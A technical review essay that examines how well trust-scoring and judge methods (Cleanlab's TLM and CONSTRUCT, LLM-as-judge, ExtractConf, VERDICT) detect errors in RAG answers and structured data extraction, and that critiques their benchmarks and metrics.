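In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can still misread the documents or make something up. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five ways to detect wrong answers in RAG systems. Ashish Sardana is the only listed author of the March 2025 paper, but the version Cleanlab posted in April also lists Mueller.

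LLM-as-judge and TLM both ran on GPT-4o mini. The other three detectors are models trained to evaluate answers. Prometheus 2 grades answers on a five-point scale, and Lynx, from Patronus AI, gives a pass or a fail. Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) estimates whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved text.

Sardana and Mueller ranked the detectors by AUROC on six datasets. They charted the curves, but in the text they named the top detectors without giving AUROC values.

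| Dataset | Questions | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Difficult questions about financial reports | TLM and LLM-as-judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | TLM and LLM-as-judge |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages | TLM, then LLM-as-judge |
| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and LLM-as-judge |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of medical papers | Prometheus and TLM |
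| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complicated subjects | Prometheus and TLM |

TLM is the only detector among the leaders on all six datasets, but it leads alone on only two, DROP and CovidQA. On the two financial datasets, it shares the lead with a plain judge prompt. Without margins, a buyer cannot tell whether TLM's extra calls are worth paying for. As in 2024, the comparison also did not give the judge as much computation as TLM.

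The comparison with the trained detectors is also uneven. Lynx was trained on four of the datasets, so Sardana and Mueller rightly left out those results. But its average then covers only FinQA and ELI5, and no detector did very well on ELI5, so that average is not comparable with the others. HHEM checks whether an answer is consistent with a retrieved passage, but the benchmark tests whether the answer is correct, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. Sardana and Mueller also excluded some datasets from the collection that supplied four of the six, because they found many labeling errors. That is a sensible reason, but it means the seller of one detector chose the test data.

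According to the paper's abstract, some detectors find wrong answers with consistently high precision and recall. The weak results on ELI5 are an exception, and AUROC does not measure precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. It has caught 80 percent of the errors with a false-alarm rate of only 10 percent, but about 70 percent of its flags are mistaken. A support team that sends every flagged answer to a person would mostly be reviewing correct answers.

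### Trust scores for agents

*Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures* (Lim and Mueller, August 2025) tested TLM on agents, which search for information over several steps before answering. Replacing every final answer that scored below 0.8 with a fallback such as "I'm not sure" reduced wrong answers by 10.0 to 56.2 percent, depending on the agent's design. Withholding answers at random would also reduce wrong answers, roughly in proportion to the number withheld, so these reductions mean little without a baseline. Plushcap's summary of the post reports that TLM did better than random filtering and self-evaluation, but does not give the margins.

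## Structured outputs scored field by field, 2025 and 2026

Companies that extract data with a language model usually ask for a structured output, normally in a text format called JSON, with named fields that each hold a declared type of value, such as a date or a number. Software can guarantee that the output follows the format, but not that the values are correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required format more than 97 percent of the time got 17 to 31 percent of individual values wrong. A single trust score can flag an output with 50 fields for review, but the reviewer still has to find which field is wrong.

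In *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) introduced a version of TLM that also scores each field. They described the method in full in early 2026, under the name CONSTRUCT. Their 2025 example is a payment of $1,530.00 for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The model extracts the vendor and currency correctly but gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as February 31. TLM gives the whole output a score of 0.18, the vendor 0.99, the currency 0.98, the total 0.16 and the date 0.03, so a reviewer can see which two fields to check.

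### Five requests to a verifier

CONSTRUCT sends five evaluation prompts to a verifier model and, unlike BSDetector, samples no alternative answers. The prompts can run in parallel for speed. Each contains the original instructions, the document, the required format and the output to check. The table also shows the relative drop in average AUROC when Goh and Mueller left out each prompt.

| Request to the verifier | What it returns | AUROC lost without it |
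|---|---|---|
| Argue that the output might be wrong, then rate it | A rating of the whole output, 0 to 100 | 4.4% |
| Rate every field strictly | A rating of each field, 0 to 100 | 3.2% |
| Choose a level of certainty for every field | One of five levels for each field | 3.6% |
| List the fields that are wrong, being extremely strict | A list of fields and a rating of the whole output, 0 to 100 | 3.8% |
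| Weigh the evidence for every field and list the doubtful ones | A list of fields and a rating of the whole output, 0 to 10 | 5.7% |

CONSTRUCT converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The five levels of certainty, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect", become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. In the last two requests, a field on the verifier's list gets 0.1 and a field left off it gets 0.9. Each field's trust score is the average of its four ratings. If the verifier rates the invoice total at 35 out of 100, calls it "Uncertain" and puts it on both lists, the score is (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.2.

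Field scores range from 0.05, when a field fails every check, to 0.95, when it passes them all. The scores of 0.99 and 0.03 in the 2025 invoice example fall outside that range, so either the product used a different formula then or the numbers were only an illustration.

The field ratings also feed into the score for the whole output, through a harmonic mean. For n fields with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

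H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

A low score has a large reciprocal, so it sharply lowers the harmonic mean. For an invoice with field scores of 0.95, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.95, the harmonic mean is 4 / (1.05 + 20 + 5 + 1.05), or about 0.15, while the ordinary mean is about 0.54. The lower figure is more useful because a single error, such as a wrong date, makes the invoice wrong even if the model copied the vendor's name correctly. CONSTRUCT then averages the harmonic mean with the verifier's ratings of the whole output.

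The harmonic mean is less sensitive to a single low-scoring field in long outputs. If one field scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the result is 0.17 for an output with four fields but 0.72 for one with 56. A team that reviews everything below 0.5 would review the short output but, based on this component alone, not the long one. Ranking is less affected, because the outputs of one task normally all have the same number of fields. Still, a team should not reuse a threshold from invoices for long forms.

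### What counts as a field

The prompts cover only top-level fields. In an insurance claim, for example, the field "policy_details" holds the policy number, holder's name, coverage type and two dates, and all five values share one score. If that score is low, a reviewer has to check all five, although the verifier's explanation may help.

The same limitation applies to lists. Cleanlab's *Using TLM via the OpenAI library*, a tutorial that predates field scores, uses a model to tag requests to a voice assistant. The model tags a request for a meeting reminder as both setting and querying the calendar. Only the first tag is right, and the whole output scores 0.688. CONSTRUCT could not show which tag is wrong either, because it would give the list a single score.

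Averaging can also hide a correct objection. In one text from Cleanlab's benchmark, a seminar has moved "NE Northeast". The model copies the whole phrase as the direction, but the answer key has only "Northeast". CONSTRUCT takes its explanation from the request that gave the lowest rating, and here the explanation correctly describes the value as redundant and inconsistent. But the field scores 0.75, so a reviewer who looks only at low scores would miss it.

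### Four datasets and their answer keys

Researchers can test a trust score only if they know which outputs are wrong. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) argue that the public answer keys were too poor to identify wrong outputs reliably. In a dataset of personal information, the key lists 18/01/1960 as a date of birth, although the text calls it the date of an examination. In a set of lease contracts, the key gives the end date of one lease as "five years". A correct output for either field would be marked wrong, and so would a trust score that rated it highly.

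Goh and Mueller corrected two existing datasets and created two new ones. The first corrected set covers companies, dates, sums of money and other items in financial news. They fixed its labels, dropped five ambiguous categories and merged two that overlapped. The second is the set of personal information, which has 56 fields. One of the new datasets contains insurance claims. The other contains small data tables, and a model has to report facts about each table, such as the number of rows and the highest value in each column. The sizes in the next table come from Cleanlab's listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

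| Dataset | Documents | Answer key | Best field accuracy | Best document accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities | About 2,120 | Corrected | 94.9% | 70.0% |
| Personal information | 100 | Corrected | 97.9% | 46.0% |
| Insurance claims | 30 | New | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Data tables | 100 | New | 96.4% | 77.0% |

Document accuracy is the share of documents with every field right. The figures are the best among five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

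High field accuracy can be misleading when most fields should be empty. In the example Goh and Mueller print from the personal information set, 52 of the 56 fields have no value. A model that left every field empty would get 93 percent of the 56 fields right.

The corrected answer keys are probably much better than the old ones, but Goh and Mueller used Cleanlab's own software, along with leading language models, to look for mistakes. People are less likely to have rechecked answers that the software accepted. If the trust scores miss the same errors as that software, they will agree with any mistakes left in the keys, and the benchmark will count that agreement as accuracy.

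### Results on the benchmark

GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, did all the verifying and judging, whichever model wrote the output. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole documents in all 20 combinations of dataset and model. It also beat both versions of LLM-as-judge at finding wrong fields. The token log-probability score varied widely from model to model and was unavailable for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

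Goh and Mueller sum up the advantage as "25% greater precision/recall" but don't explain how they calculated it. Their main charts show AUROC, which is neither precision nor recall, so a buyer can't count on finding 25 percent more errors.

They also measured precision, the share of the K lowest-scored outputs that were wrong, where K is the total number of wrong outputs in the dataset. CONSTRUCT came first on this too, for documents and for fields, but the measure makes every method look better than it is when most outputs are wrong. GPT-5 made at least one error in 21 of the 30 insurance claims, so picking 21 claims at random would give a precision of 70 percent on average.

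Another reason the insurance results are weak evidence is that they include only nine correct outputs and 21 wrong ones, so chance alone could move an AUROC of 0.8 by more than 0.15 in either direction. The gaps between methods are somewhat more reliable than the individual AUROCs because all the methods scored the same claims. The financial dataset, with about 2,120 documents, provides much stronger evidence.

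Using a separate judge request for each field found wrong fields better than using a single request for all of them. However, an output with 56 fields then needs 56 requests, compared with five for CONSTRUCT. Some of Cleanlab's customers hit their suppliers' usage limits when they tried this on financial documents with more than 50 fields. For shorter outputs, CONSTRUCT may not reduce the number of requests. An insurance claim has only four top-level fields, so separate judging takes four requests, one fewer than CONSTRUCT.

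### A judge prompt written for chatbots

CONSTRUCT consists of evaluation prompts, so it is a form of LLM-as-judge. In its results, five particular judge prompts combined do better than another judge prompt, but this does not show that trust scoring beats judging.

The losing prompt was also a poor choice for the task. Goh and Mueller adapted it from a well-known 2023 prompt for grading chatbot answers. The judge must consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and give a rating from 1 to 10. An extracted invoice with one wrong digit is still relevant and detailed, and it should not be creative. CONSTRUCT's prompts describe the output as coming from an untrustworthy assistant. One instructs the verifier to penalize partly correct values and never to give more than 50 to a value it cannot verify. Even Cleanlab's 2024 self-evaluation prompt, with its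 question of whether an answer was good and accurate, would have been a fairer comparison.

The published results omit two simple comparisons, one using a single strict CONSTRUCT prompt and the other using the same strict prompt run five times. The first would show how much of the gain comes from better wording, and the second would show whether five different prompts are better than five repetitions. Neither can be determined from the test that leaves out one request at a time, because it reduces the number of ratings and the variety of prompts together.

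Evidence from a related task suggests that prompt wording matters. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models judge whether long research reports and records of coding agents' work met specific requirements, using 2,458 cases labeled by human annotators. Weaker judges were more sensitive to changes in the prompt, which is a reason to expect a large effect with a model as small as GPT-4.1-mini. Checking several requirements in one request saved computation but reduced accuracy, much as it did in Cleanlab's test of single and separate judge requests.

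The benefit of repeating a judgment is harder to predict. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting over repeated judgments helped, though each extra vote added less. Merdjanovska and colleagues, however, gained little from averaging repeated ratings on classification labels. If extraction is more like labeling, five different prompts may well help more than five copies of one, and CONSTRUCT's design would deserve some of the credit.

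Goh and Mueller report that adding various kinds of sixth request improved AUROC by less than 1 percent. They tried many kinds of request on the same four datasets used for the final results. If they also chose the five prompts using those datasets, the reported advantage is probably somewhat larger than a user would see on new documents.

Other researchers can run the missing comparisons because Cleanlab has published the prompts, the benchmark and the TLM code. The code repository, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), dates from December 17, 2025, and has a permissive Apache 2.0 license. Cleanlab lists structured outputs and data extraction among the uses of the installable package, *Core functionality for TLM*. It was still updating the code in mid-January 2026, the month the company was sold.

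### Reviewing 1 to 5 percent of cases

Goh and Mueller write that trust scores let teams focus human review on the 1 to 5 percent of cases where the model is untrustworthy, while it handles the other 95 to 99 percent accurately. Their benchmark results fall well short of this if each document counts as one case. The best result was Gemini 3 Pro's on data tables, with 77 of 100 documents fully correct. Even if a perfect trust score limited review to five documents, all of them wrong, 18 of the remaining 95 would still be wrong, or about 19 percent.

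The claim is more plausible if a case means a single field. Gemini 3 Pro got 3.6 percent of the data-table fields wrong, so a perfect ranking would put all the errors in the lowest-scoring 5 percent. On personal information, the best models got only 2.1 percent of fields wrong, but a reviewer would have to open at least 54 of the 100 documents to correct those errors. On insurance claims, more than a fifth of the fields were wrong, so reviewing 5 percent of them would not be enough under any ranking.

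Goh and Mueller's figure, however, describes their customers' document processing rather than the benchmark, and everyday documents may be much easier than the benchmark's. If a model gets 98 percent of a company's invoices fully right, reviewing the lowest-scoring 5 percent could remove most of the errors. Goh and Mueller report that several finance and insurance companies found the scores critical to deploying their applications, but they give no error rates for those companies.

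Gurram's independent study *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports less encouraging results on a difficult task. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 shop receipts, and automatic grading found only 49 percent of them correct. Gurram then scored each field using five signals, including the model's stated confidence, agreement among three samples and whether the value could be located in the document. With a target of at most 10 percent errors among accepted fields, a team could accept about 32 percent of the fields and would have to review the rest. The automatic grading was too harsh, since human graders found only 1.3 percent of the accepted fields wrong, so a team could probably have accepted more, though still far less than 95 percent.

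Gurram notes that Cleanlab's field scores come with no guarantee about the error rate among accepted fields. A team can set its own threshold by checking a sample, but errors tend to cluster in the same documents. In Gurram's data, this clustering meant that 1,000 checked fields gave only about as much information as 500 independent ones.

Tied scores can also reduce the share of fields that can be accepted under a strict guarantee. In one of Gurram's tests, that share fell from 3 percent to 0.1 percent when a fault left the score with far fewer distinct values. CONSTRUCT is likely to produce many ties because every field that passes all four checks gets exactly 0.95.

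### Rival methods that look at the page

Two other methods from 2026 also score individual fields, but their developers did not compare them with CONSTRUCT. Both use evidence from the document's image, which matters for data extracted from scans. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns images into text, may misread a blurred 3 as an 8. A verifier given only the resulting text has no evidence that the 8 is wrong. CONSTRUCT's benchmark supplies its documents as text, so it hardly tests this kind of error.

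Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, calls CONSTRUCT "document-unaware" for this reason. Kumar's ExtractConf has GPT-4o read each document twice, once to fill in the requested fields and once to list whatever values stand out. A trained classifier then combines the agreement between the two readings with token probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness and the position of each value on the page. On invoices, ExtractConf reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.744 for agreement among five samples and 0.692 for the model's stated confidence. OCR information alone reached 0.896. Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 labeled fields and tested it on only 267.

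Kumar also reports that sending the lowest-scoring 20 percent of fields to people left the rest 99.1 percent accurate. This cannot be right for that test set, because about 71 of its 267 fields were wrong. Even if all 53 fields sent to people were errors, about 18 errors would remain among the other 214, limiting accuracy to about 92 percent.

The other rival, *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), comes from Quantiphi, an AI services company. It uses a small vision model to mark where each value appears on the page. A classifier then scores the value and its location separately, using the vision model's internal activity and other signals, such as an OCR check of the marked area. Separate scores are useful because a model can extract the right amount but point an auditor to the wrong line.

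The value score had an AUROC between 0.914 and 0.940 on the kinds of documents used in training. It fell to between 0.61 and 0.62 on a new set of shareholding notices and to about 0.79 on another set of forms. Harikrishnan and colleagues restored much of the location score's accuracy with about 120 labeled fields from each new dataset, raising its AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the forms.

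This loss of accuracy on unfamiliar documents is the best argument for CONSTRUCT. It needs no labeled examples and no access to a model's internals, so a company can use it on a new type of form the same day. A company that processes the same type of scanned invoice every month can justify labeling a few hundred fields, and a trained method that also examines the page may be the better choice there.
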